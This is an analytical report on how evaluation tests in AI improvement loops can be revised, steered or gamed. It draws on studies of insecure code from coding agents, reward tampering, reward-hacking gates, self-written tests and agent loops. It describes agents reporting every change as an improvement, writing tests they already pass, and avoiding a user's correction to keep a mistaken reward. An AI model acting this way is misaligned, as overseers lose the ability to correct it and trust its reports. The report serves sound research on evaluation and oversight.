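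Now suppose the 20 acceptable programs are secure, and the operator adds 10 programs that work but are insecure and labels them unacceptable. The old test classifies 40 of the 50 programs correctly, and the new test classifies all 50 correctly. The reference now supports the correction, but only because someone had already decided that security matters.

### The same reversal in real systems

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found such a reversal among current coding agents. The benchmark turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks, which ask an agent to write a function, a whole file or a larger part of a project. The task descriptions never mention security. One set of hidden tests checks whether the program works, and another attacks it.

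Kimi-K3 wrote working programs for 411 of the 450 tasks, the most of the six systems tested, but only 74 of those programs were secure, the fewest of the six. Claude Fable 5 wrote 410 working programs, of which 113 were secure. An operator who counted only working programs would have preferred Kimi-K3 by one task.

In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks, and its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests. The program failed all four security tests because it created any type of object specified in an uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol restricted how their programs read the file, and passed both sets of tests.

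These security tests deliberately demand something the description never mentions. One could object that this is unfair, since OpenAI counted such tests as defective when it audited SWE-bench Verified. The objection can only be answered by considering what people want the program for. Anyone who asks for an import service expects it to be safe against hostile files, but wouldn't expect a function to have one particular name.

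 That answer rests on a judgement about purpose, and neither test's scores can supply it.

The benchmark also measures whether a system writes secure code without being asked. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. An operator who adopts such a test has to decide whether to select for systems that write secure code unprompted or to state the requirement in the task.

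### The theory behind judging by the old criteria

There is a serious argument for using the old standard, despite its bias against change. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study agents that learn to act in ways that bring them high reward. If such an agent can influence the program that computes its reward, it may get more reward by changing that program, which they call reward tampering, than by doing the task.

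One remedy is to have the agent rate every plan by its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. An ordinary agent tries to maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward settings at that time. Under the remedy, an agent choosing at time k tries to maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). The agent then gains nothing by making future settings more generous, because those settings no longer appear in the sum.

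Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may change its own code, including its objective, only after proving that the change is beneficial by its present objective. Requiring a proof keeps the machine from accepting a change because of a lucky result, but it doesn't correct a wrong objective. If the objective is to write as many working programs as possible, the machine can't prove that replacing A with B is beneficial, because the replacement isn't beneficial by that objective.

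A small simulated world shows what can go wrong. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards the agent for rocks. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward settings itself by stepping on other squares.

- An ordinary agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both.
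- An agent that uses its current reward and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. By its current reward, a future spent on diamonds is a loss.
- An agent that uses its current reward but plans as if its later actions would serve that reward too has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds.
- An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence of what the designers want goes to the user as soon as possible.

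Using the current reward to judge changes prevents the agent from raising its own reward, but it may also lead the agent to protect a mistake. Planning without regard to future corrections removes the motive to protect the mistake, as long as the reward settings affect only the reward. If people can see the settings, for example, the agent might change them to appear cooperative.

The agent that looks for evidence of the designers' wishes comes closest to judging by purpose. But it has to assume how the user's corrections relate to those wishes, and if that assumption is wrong, it may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

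### MCVL: the old standard as a gate

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned this theory into a working method, MCVL. The agents learn from a store of past experience. Each item in the store records a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. MCVL controls which new items enter the store.

If an observed reward differs enough from the agent's prediction, MCVL trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new item and one without it. It then runs both copies in the task or in a model of it, and scores each run with the agent's present estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison:

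G = Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t) + γ^n · Q(s_n, a_n), with t running from 0 to n − 1.

R is the predicted reward for taking action a_t in situation s_t, and Q is the predicted value of everything from step n onwards. The factor γ is below 1, so later rewards get less weight. MCVL stores the new item only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high on average as the other copy.

Suppose each copy's average score is within ε of its true performance, meaning its performance on the task the designers intended. Then accepting an item can make the trained copy at most 2ε worse than the other, and any item that would make it more than 2ε better is accepted. This guarantee therefore assumes that the old standard is already nearly right.

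Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds, simple worlds made of squares, and on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each task had a loophole. For instance, a robot arm that was supposed to reach a target could earn 50 extra points by staying in one small region for 15 steps. Ordinary learning agents exploited the loopholes. In all seven tasks, MCVL ended up performing about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, which MCVL never saw. Training the robots with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary learning.

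MCVL needs seed data, which is early experience without any exploitation, to teach the agent what to value. For the gridworlds, this data came from versions without the loophole. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the loophole. In a box-moving gridworld, MCVL without seed training did no better than the ordinary agent, but after 300 steps of seed training, every run avoided the exploit.

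The seed data probably accounted for most of the agent's performance. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the gate and froze the reward model after seed training, the agent still matched an agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The gate mattered most in a gridworld where an agent could take a forbidden shortcut whenever its supervisor was absent. There the frozen reward model contained errors, and without the gate, nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward.

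All seven tasks begin with a sound standard and then introduce a misleading reward. In one, a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent first learns to value diamonds, and a switch later makes rocks earn more reward. In the original version, the mistake comes first. MCVL's gate would probably block the correction there, because an agent that collects diamonds would score badly under an estimate that favours rocks. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences, and that the gate may admit an exploit that the evaluator already scores highly.

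These results support using the old criteria to limit losses, but not to decide whether a correction is right. An operator could adopt the security test on condition that the number of working programs falls by no more than three in 100. B would fail that condition because it loses five. The old test measures this loss, but people have to decide whether gaining 20 secure programs is worth losing five working ones.

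The conflict may often be milder than in this example. When Wu and colleagues reminded four systems about security, the share of programs that worked changed by −3.2 to +2.5 percentage points. For three of the four systems, the share that were both working and secure rose by at least 15 points.

### What a fixed reference leaves out, and how it wears out

Labelled examples avoid the circularity of letting the old or new test judge the revision. Good ones are possible even for security. Wu and colleagues had the code from before and after each vulnerability was repaired. They accepted a pair of test suites only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. They also required the vulnerable code to fail the security tests after they pasted in the repair as comments, which didn't change the code's behaviour. At least one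 older test had accepted a program after someone added a single comment.

Such examples can show whether a new security test works, but only for the weaknesses they cover. Iacob and colleagues recognise this limit in their Red Queen system, which replaces an evaluator only when a new one does better on a fixed reference. They write that a good reference keeps evaluators accurate but "confines them to its own decision boundary". Improving beyond that boundary requires an additional objective, which someone has to choose.

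A reference also stops being useful after a loop has used it to choose enough evaluators. Suppose it has 100 examples, and the current evaluator judges 80 of them correctly. If each replacement has to judge more examples correctly than the last, there can be at most 20 replacements. After that, the loop can't use the reference to identify a better evaluator, even if many exist.

Luck becomes a problem much sooner, just as it does when a loop keeps the highest-scoring candidate. If an operator compares this evaluator with 99 equally accurate challengers whose errors are independent, the highest scorer will appear about ten points better on average. Limiting the loop to a few replacements doesn't prevent this, because the false gain depends on how many challengers it tries.

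The operator can slow this wear with the methods used for any held-out set, but none of those methods adds a kind of example that the set lacks.

### When the auditor shares the evaluator's bias

An audit by another grader doesn't necessarily reveal what the evaluator leaves out. If the auditor shares a fraction λ of the bias that inflates the evaluator's scores, the formula by Chen and colleagues is, apart from random error,

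audited gain = true gain + λ × growth in bias.

In the coding example, let true quality be the number of programs that work and are secure. The old test's bias is then the number that work but are insecure, which is 70 for A and 45 for B. If the auditor misses the same share of insecure programs in every system, λ is that share.

Suppose the loop started from a system that wrote 70 working programs, 20 of them secure, so its bias was 50. Moving from this system to A brings no true gain and increases the bias by 20. Moving from A to B brings a true gain of 20 and reduces the bias by 25.

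| Share of insecure programs the auditor misses (λ) | Audited gain, start to A | Audited gain, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +20 |
| 0.5 | +10 | +7.5 |
| 0.8 | +16 | 0 |
| 1 | +20 | −5 |

An auditor who misses half of the insecure programs reports ten points of progress where there was none, and reports less than half of the real progress from A to B. An auditor who misses more than 80% ranks B below A, so the audit would be evidence against the correction.

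If the operator knows λ, simple algebra recovers the true gain:

true gain = (audited gain − λ × gain on the old test) / (1 − λ).

For the move from A to B with λ = 0.5, this gives (7.5 + 2.5)/0.5 = 20. Finding λ is hard here because it would take programs that an actual attack has shown to be insecure. An operator who has such programs can add them to the reference directly. If nobody has thought of security, nobody will know to measure this λ.

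### Three replies

People who want the loop to improve its evaluators can reply that the reference could change, with people labelling new outputs from the current system in each epoch. This would counter wear and bring in new kinds of work, but it would cover security only if the labellers checked for it. Someone who only tried out Kimi-K3's import service would probably have labelled it acceptable. Careful labelling also takes a long time. The security experts who reviewed the benchmark's tasks needed 20 to 45 minutes for each vulnerability, so one pass over 150 vulnerabilities takes 50 to 113 hours.

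Those who prefer frozen tests can keep a second reference that never influences selection. Iacob and colleagues set aside such data for use after the search, and Zhang and colleagues audited their evolving metric in a similar way. This is a good check on whether selection has made the first reference less reliable. The lucky evaluator that scored 90% on the first reference would score about 80% on the second. But if both sets of labels leave out security, their agreement proves little. The second reference also becomes less reliable once the operator uses its results to choose another evaluator, so using it only to stop a run is safer.

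Supporters of change control can accept that the final check is a judgement about purpose. People can't use labels to decide whether a coding agent ought to write secure code, because the labels only record someone's answer to that question. The authority for a change eventually rests on what people accept, as it does when a country uses its constitution's amendment rules to change those same rules.

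A vague purpose could justify almost any revision. An approver can reduce this risk by describing a specific harm that the old test misses, before learning which candidate would benefit. In the security example, the approver could describe an import service that works but that a hostile file can take over. The operator can then add such cases to the reference so that a program can apply the same judgement to later revisions.

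When the problem is a missing criterion, arguing from the test's purpose seems strongest, because new labels and second references help only after someone has recognised what is missing. When the problem is wear, a second reference is more useful than another opinion, because an approver can't tell a lucky evaluator from a good one by reading their descriptions.

### An experiment to separate the answers

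Researchers could test these replies on a coding loop that starts with only functional tests and a reference without security cases. As the final measure, they would use a separate set of security tests that neither the loop nor the judges of revisions could access. At the end of each epoch, every judge would consider the same mix of proposed revisions. Some revisions would add sound security checks, some would add checks that a comment in the code can satisfy, and others would only fit quirks of the reference.

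Different runs would use different judges, with the same number of hours of human work wherever people take part:

- the old test's scores
- one fixed reference, used repeatedly
- a reference with new human labels in each epoch
- a fixed reference, plus a second one that can only block a revision
- people who know the system's purpose but not the candidates' scores

The researchers don't need to run an experiment on judging a new test by its own scores, because that method would never reject a revision. For each of the other judges, they would count the sound and unsound revisions it adopted, and the working and secure programs the final system wrote. They shouldn't tell the labellers or approvers that the study is about security, since that would supply the judgement they want to test.

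To separate wear from missing criteria, the researchers should also vary the number of challengers, for example from 10 to 1,000, and repeat the runs with security cases added to the reference. If wear is the main problem, the second reference should help most with 1,000 challengers, even when security cases are included. If missing criteria are the main problem, the repeatedly used reference should reject or ignore sound security checks even with ten challengers, and adding security cases should fix this.

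The hardest version would involve a fault that people are less likely to think of. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, eight of the vulnerabilities exposed private information. Six systems made a total of 144 attempts at those tasks, and only one attempt produced a program that worked and avoided the fault. If approvers who knew only the system's purpose also failed to ask for this protection, an operator would need people to search for missing criteria as well as people to approve proposed revisions.

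## Whether those being tested can steer the revision

People look hardest for faults in a test when those faults lower their scores. Every fault they report may be real, but the revised test can still favour their own system because they had no reason to report the others. An optimizer that can report faults or write new tasks is in the same position. Either can also steer the revision without touching the scoring code, by supplying the new test data, choosing when the test changes, setting a favourable baseline at the changeover, or trying several versions in private and keeping the best.

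### Correcting only the faults that cost points

Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and a coding system solves 600. The test wrongly fails 60 of the correct solutions and wrongly passes 60 of the incorrect ones. The system's score is 540 + 60 = 600, or 60%, which happens to be right.

The team behind the system now reviews its 400 failures, finds the 60 correct solutions among them and has the test repaired so that they pass. Each repair is justified. The score rises to 660, or 66%, although the system hasn't changed. The 60 incorrect solutions that passed still pass, because nobody on the team had a reason to look at passes.

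In general, let q be the share of tasks the system really solves, a the share of correct work that the test fails, and b the share of incorrect work that it passes. Then

score before = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b,

score after = q + (1 − q)b.

The score rises by qa, which here is 0.6 × 0.1, or six points. It ends up too high by (1 − q)b, which is 0.4 × 0.15, also six points.

The repairs also distort comparisons. Suppose a rival system is equally good and the test wrongly fails 60 of its correct solutions too, but only 30 of those are on tasks the first team had repaired. The first system gains six points and the rival three, so the first system leads by three points without being any better.

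A random-sample audit removes this bias. Reviewers draw 200 of the 1,000 results at random, including both passes and failures, and judge each one without seeing whether it passed the test. After the team's repairs, they would find about 12 wrong passes and no wrong failures. Twelve in 200 is six percentage points, so the estimate would fall from 66% back to 60%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Before the repairs, they would have found about 12 mistakes of each kind, leaving the score at 60%.

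This works for any mixture of mistakes because every mistake has the same chance of entering the sample. Before the repairs, the expected correction is qa − (1 − q)b, the difference between the true score and the test's score. Reviewers can check a larger share of the failures than of the passes if they weight the results. If they check 100 of the 400 original failures and 100 of the 600 passes, each mistake among the failures counts as four and each mistake among the passes counts as six.

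Audits of real benchmarks often start from failures, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did. This finds unfair tasks efficiently, but it can't show how far a score is from the truth, or even whether it is too high or too low.

### When the system writes its own tests

A system that supplies the new test data can write tests it already passes, so it doesn't have to hide any faults. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had seven language models each write a program to play an Atari video game, along with tests for that program. Each model could revise both over ten rounds. The researchers measured the program's real performance under slightly different playing conditions that the model never saw.

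Across the seven models and five games, every final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but 15 of the 35 programs played worse than a player choosing moves at random. In Pong, six of the seven models finished with the lowest possible score.

This doesn't show that the models cheated, because they didn't know the conditions of the hidden evaluation and an honest test could also have missed the failure. Some models never found a good strategy. Others found one and then overwrote it, and their tests changed along with the program and gave no warning.

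Two rules about the tests did not fix this. One allowed the model only to make its tests stricter, and the other required the program to beat a trivial opponent. On the game Breakout, four of the six models compared did worse under each rule than with no rule. A model can obey the first rule by adding demanding tests for situations that rarely arise in play.

Guo and colleagues then added a sealed audit that the model could not write or inspect. After each round, the audit compared the new program with the current one and rejected the new program if it was clearly worse. The model received only a pass or fail result. All six models scored higher on Breakout with the audit than without protection, and one model's score rose from 7.9 to 30.0.

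Most of that benefit may come from being able to reject a bad change, whoever judges it. When the researchers gave each method the same number of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the sealed audit. A gate that kept the old program when the new one failed the model's own tests reached 13.9, about four-fifths of the sealed audit's gain over no protection. The comparison covered only four models and one game, so the remaining difference is weak evidence for the sealed audit.

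New test data can also carry over an old bias without anyone intending it. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, warn that an evaluator's blind spots may grow if people or programs revise it using outputs it selected earlier. For instance, if an evaluator gives long answers higher scores, a reference set built from its top-scoring answers will contain mostly long ones, and a successor with the same bias will appear accurate.

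### A reviewer who sees only the system's account

An independent reviewer can also go wrong if the system supplies all the evidence. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an agent's changes. In their July 2026 experiment, they asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator that the agent could not access counted signups from a fixed group of artificial visitors.

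The first arrangement accepted any change that the agent reported as an improvement. In the second, a stronger model read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the signup counts. The third accepted a change only if signups rose. Park and Choi ran each arrangement three times for six rounds, starting from an average of 33.3 signups.

| Who decides | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Good changes rejected | Signups, best and final |
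|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 6.0 of 6 | 56% | 0% | 95.0, then 76.7 |
| A separate model | 3.0 of 6 | 44% | 38% | 100.0, then 86.7 |
| The signup count | 2.7 of 6 | 0% by design | 0% by design | 113.0, then 113.0 |

The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 rounds, so its reports did not help distinguish good changes from bad ones. The separate model was more critical but still made mistakes. It accepted a new banner and list of benefits as a clean change, and signups fell by 23. It also rejected rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups.

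The zeros for the signup count aren't findings, because that gate uses the same count that defines a good change. A second task is a better check on the explanation. Success on it meant meeting five written requirements that anyone could verify from the files, such as having a form and exactly three steps. The separate model made no mistakes on this task, so it was evidently capable of judging, but nothing in the first task's files showed how visitors would react.

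Guo and colleagues give a limit that fits this result. Let D be the largest difference between good and bad changes in the probability of any visible evidence. For any gate that uses only that evidence,

share of bad changes accepted + share of good changes rejected ≥ 1 − D.

The separate model in the signup experiment accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 38% of those that did. These error rates add up to 78%, only slightly better than the 100% expected from a coin toss, though the figure is rough because it comes from only 18 rounds. An operator who wants better decisions about a revision may therefore gain more from new evidence than from a smarter reviewer.

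Park and Choi also revised a test of their own. Before the experiment, they registered a measure that counted accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and afterwards they broadened it to include harmful changes. All three arrangements score zero on the original measure, so the main hypothesis is undecidable, but the results support it on the broader one. They had a good reason for the change, since losing signups is worse than having no effect, and they disclosed it and reported both versions. Still, they made the change knowing the results, so their experiment is better treated as exploratory. It is also small, with one agent and a simulator whose settings determine how often plausible changes fail.

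The outside count also had a fault. It rewarded the agent for removing the email confirmation step, because more people then finished signing up. The separate model rejected that change because it would only add unverified accounts. If the agent could choose which faults to report, it would have no reason to report this one.

### A baseline that was still open

Carmakers' preparation for a new emissions test is well documented. The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars. Until 2017, laboratories used a test called the NEDC, which understated emissions on the road by a growing margin. The EU then began to replace it with the WLTP, a longer and more demanding test that gives higher figures for the same car.

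The old limits therefore needed translating. In 2017 the European Commission proposed that the 2025 target should be 15% below a starting value for 2021. Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, set out the calculation. Ignoring adjustments for the weight of the cars, a carmaker's starting value is

95 g/km × (its 2020 average on the new test) / (its 2020 average on the old test).

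A carmaker could loosen its later targets by scoring low on the old test and high on the new one. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* said the Commission had unintentionally created a huge incentive to do this. The institute had already discussed the problem in October 2017.

In July 2018 the Commission reported that carmakers were inflating their WLTP emissions figures. Its scientists examined 114 sets of test data. According to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, declared emissions were on average 4.5% higher than measured emissions. The National reported that the gap reached 13% for some models. The scientists also found some evidence that carmakers had set up their test cars differently for the two tests, to raise the result on one and lower it on the other.

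*EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (Müller, 2018) reported that the carmakers denied any trickery. The German industry association said reporting higher emissions would be counterproductive. This is partly plausible, because buyers may pay more tax on a car with higher official emissions. The rules also required carmakers to add a margin of 1% to the measured value if they had tested a car only once. But that margin explains only a small part of an average gap of 4.5%, and none of the alleged differences in how carmakers set up the cars.

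*Documents reveal*, a press release by the campaign group Transport & Environment, calculated the possible effect. In its example, a car would emit 100 g/km in a proper test. If the maker raises the measured value by 5% and then declares a value 4.5% higher again, the baseline becomes about 110 g/km. A 15% cut from that baseline gives a target of 93.5 g/km, which is only 6.5% below the car's true emissions, less than half the intended cut.

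The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/631 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), kept the percentage cuts but based them on measured values instead of declared ones. It also notes that officials had clarified the conditions for taking the measurements. Both changes were necessary because, in the campaign group's example, using measured values alone would still give a baseline of 105 g/km, and the true cut would be 10.75% instead of 15%.

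Suarez and colleagues used the measured values to calculate a starting value of 110.1 g/km for all new cars and a 2025 target of 93.6 g/km. If declared values across the whole fleet had been 4.5% higher, as in the 2018 sample, the target would have been 97.8 g/km. Carmakers pay €95 per car for each gram over their target, so the higher target would have saved a maker that missed it about €400 a car. The correction didn't apply to the targets for 2021 to 2024, which still used declared values.

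An improvement loop has the same weakness if its operator announces that future candidates must beat the current system's score on a new test by, say, five points. Whoever controls the current system then gains from a low first score. The optimizer could keep that score low without changing the test, by holding back an improvement until after the measurement.

### Choosing the moment

The same emissions law also shows why timing matters. Its 2025 targets took effect on 1 January 2025. That June, the EU amended the law so that each carmaker has to meet its target only on average over 2025 to 2027, according to the EU's consolidated text of the regulation.

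A carmaker might be 6 g/km over its target in 2025, exactly on target in 2026 and 6 g/km under it in 2027, with equal sales each year. It would have owed €570 for every car sold in 2025 under the original rule, but it owes nothing under the amended rule, which averages the three years. There may be good reasons to give an industry more time, but by June carmakers had several months of sales figures and could see who would benefit. Nobody could have known who would benefit if legislators had adopted the same average in 2019.

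In an improvement loop, a team benefits from choosing when the test changes, even if the new test is fair. Suppose the optimizer produces a new candidate every epoch, and the new test has an even chance of ranking that candidate above the current system. The team has a 50% chance of a favourable switch if the date is fixed in advance, but if it can request the change at any time, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one favourable epoch in the first five.

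### The best of several private tries

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores AI models by showing people anonymous answers from two models and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model there and published only one version's score. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard. Google had ten between January and March 2025.

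Publishing only the best of several scores raises the published score even if the versions tested are identical, because the highest score is partly luck, as it is in a loop. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Cohere, demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model, which they also submitted, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

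LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much this matters. It notes that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping error margins. It also rejects a simulation in which ten private versions raised the best score by about 100 points, because that figure depends on a spread between versions that the researchers chose. The criticism is fair, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* elsewhere puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expects the effect to vanish as new votes arrive.

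Much of this disagreement comes from the number of votes. The best of 27 identical versions scores about two standard errors above their average. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points, or a standard error of about ten, so a company with 27 such copies could expect to gain 20 points by luck. LMArena's figures imply a standard error of about five points and a gain of ten.

Any real difference between versions remains after new votes correct for luck. LMArena considers that a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the operators' first replies had skipped the main point: companies have an incentive to game a leaderboard if they can submit dozens of models and hide all but the winner. Both can be right, because voters may really prefer the chosen version, but for its style rather than its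 accuracy, in which case further votes will only confirm its lead.

Developers can also collect data by testing private versions. Cohere could collect 19.4% of the prompts by entering three versions, compared with 5.9% by entering one. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data could raise a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't establish a similar gain on the Arena.

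LMArena did change its rules. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena said it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after the release. It also promised to state openly that every company may test several versions. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including limiting companies to perhaps three private versions at a time and permanently publishing every score.

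The same selection can happen with drafts of a test. Suppose ten drafts of a revision are equally defensible, and each moves a candidate's score up or down at random with a standard deviation of two points. A team that tries all ten and proposes the highest-scoring one can expect a gain of about three points. An approver who sees only that draft won't find anything wrong with it. The request therefore has to list every draft that anyone scored, and an approver who doesn't know the results should choose among them.

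### Developers who revise their own thresholds

AI companies also write the safety rules that determine whether they may continue developing or releasing their own models. A company therefore has the authority to change its own test and doesn't need any of the indirect routes.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules, had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026, saying that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful competitors carried on.

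Critics saw the change as evidence that the company would not restrain itself. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision.

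Anthropic's revision meets some of the standards for a legitimate revision but not others. The company had the authority to change its own policy, did so openly, and gave a reason that would apply equally to any developer in the same position. But it gained directly from the change, and no outside body had to approve it. Competitors already existed when Anthropic made the commitment, so critics can reasonably ask what had changed. A defender could answer that promising to stop even if others didn't made more sense when every developer seemed likely to face similar limits. Even if that answer is right, it would have been more convincing from someone who didn't stand to benefit.

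By contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of internal standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

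Here a company apparently held back a release because of a threshold it had set, even though doing so hurt the company. This is some evidence that companies can follow their own internal rules, though it is only one case and the company judged itself. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same version of the tests to confirm that the standard did not change.

The two decisions also differ in what was at stake. OpenAI delayed one model for weeks, whereas Anthropic's old commitment could have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate. A company that accepts a month's delay under one rule may still abandon another that could make it lose its place in the market, so outside approval is most useful for the strictest thresholds.

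### Which defences have evidence behind them

Separating duties is the defence with the most evidence, although the experiments apply it to changes in a system rather than changes in a test. In the Atari and website experiments, loops did better when the choice of what to keep was based on something other than the agent's own report. An independent examiner also needs to control the samples as well as the scoring. In the emissions case, approval authorities supervised the official measurements, but carmakers prepared the cars.

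Hiding the examiner's results from the system also seems to help. When Guo and colleagues revealed the sealed audit's scores after rejections, five of the six models did worse on Breakout and one did equally well. One model's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7. The scores varied greatly between the three runs of each model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But Park and Choi found almost no difference between telling the agent the signup count and telling it only the verdict, with averages of 113.0 and 110.0. Six rounds may be too few for an agent to learn how to exploit such numbers.

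None of these experiments tested the second defence, which is to decide without knowing who gains. Clinical trials and some constitutional rules rely on it, but no one has measured its effect on revisions in improvement loops. It would not have helped with the one-sided repairs to the coding test, because each of the 60 repairs was correct and a blind approver would have accepted them all. Finding what those repairs missed requires a sample that includes the passes.

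The third defence is to apply changes only to future candidates. New votes at Chatbot Arena work this way, and for a sound statistical reason they should remove the luck in an old score. But the emissions targets also applied only to the future, which made them easy to steer. Carmakers knew the formula years ahead, before the tests that would set their baseline. An operator can avoid this by measuring the baseline on saved copies of systems that existed before anyone proposed the change.

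## Whether scores can be compared across a revision

Even a revision that nobody has steered leaves the operator with two sets of scores. Suppose a system scored 80 on the old test and its successor scores 77 on the new one. The successor may be worse, or the new test may be harder. Unless the operator can link the two versions, nobody can say whether the run is still improving.

Criterion drift, the shift in scale when a loop changes its own judge, can make a rising curve just as misleading. Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed reference solves only part of the problem. It can show that the fifth evaluator agrees with the labelled examples more often than the fourth did, but not whether an output scored 70 by one is as good as an output scored 70 by the other. In their census, 45 of the 90 studies report that gains accumulate over the rounds, but only 27 of those audit the system across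 rounds or checkpoints. Only seven report development and audit scores for the same rounds.

If only the evaluator has changed, the operator can avoid linking by having the new evaluator mark all the saved outputs. New tasks require running the old systems again, which costs money and is impossible once a supplier has withdrawn the underlying models. The operator then has to score a few systems on both versions and estimate the rest.

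### Scoring the same systems twice

An *overlap run* scores the same systems on the old and the new version of a test. Designers of school exams have long done something similar, and they call the conversion equating. A simple method matches the averages and the spreads. If x is a score on the new version, the equivalent score on the old one is

y = m_old + (s_old / s_new) · (x − m_new),

where m is the average score of the common systems on each version and s is the standard deviation.

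Suppose the operator has five saved systems.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | System 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 66 | 70 | 74 | 80 | 70 |
| New version, same spread | 54 | 60 | 64 | 68 | 74 | 64 |
| New version, wider spread | 49 | 58 | 64 | 70 | 79 | 64 |

In the second row, the new version is six points harder for every system, so the formula reduces to y = x + 6. The successor's 77 is equivalent to 83 on the old version, so the successor is three points better than the system that scored 80.

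In the third row, the new version is again six points harder on average, but it spreads the systems' scores out 1.5 times as much. A score of 77 on the new version is now equivalent to 70 + 13/1.5, or 78.7, on the old one, so the successor is slightly worse. An operator who only added back the average difference would get the wrong answer.

Estimating the spread takes more systems than most revisions have. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined two published links between AI benchmarks, which rest on seven and six common systems. Links that small can reliably detect only a stretch of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 and 23 systems, respectively, if the noise and the range of scores stayed the same. Choosing systems from across the whole range can reduce those numbers. A loop's latest versions tend to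 have similar scores, so its operator should include early versions and perhaps some deliberately weakened ones.

AI systems are better suited than students to taking two versions of a test. A student may learn from the first or be tired by the second, but an operator can restore a saved AI system to the same state before each. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this property to put a large bank of questions on one scale. It analyses the questions in separate blocks and links the blocks through the models, which have all answered every question.

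### One scale for many tests

The old and new tests can share tasks instead of systems. If they have 30 tasks in common, the operator can compare the old systems with the new ones on those tasks, then use that comparison to work out how hard the other tasks are.

Item response theory does both jobs at once. It gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and it predicts the chance of success as

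P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The slope a describes how sharply the task separates stronger systems from weaker ones. With a slope of 1, a system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. The systems don't all have to take the same test, as long as the tests have enough systems or tasks in common.

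The research institute Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but it fits a curve to each benchmark instead of each question. The fit gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. They have no benchmark in common, but a third model has scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's. The new model is therefore four units ahead of the old one.

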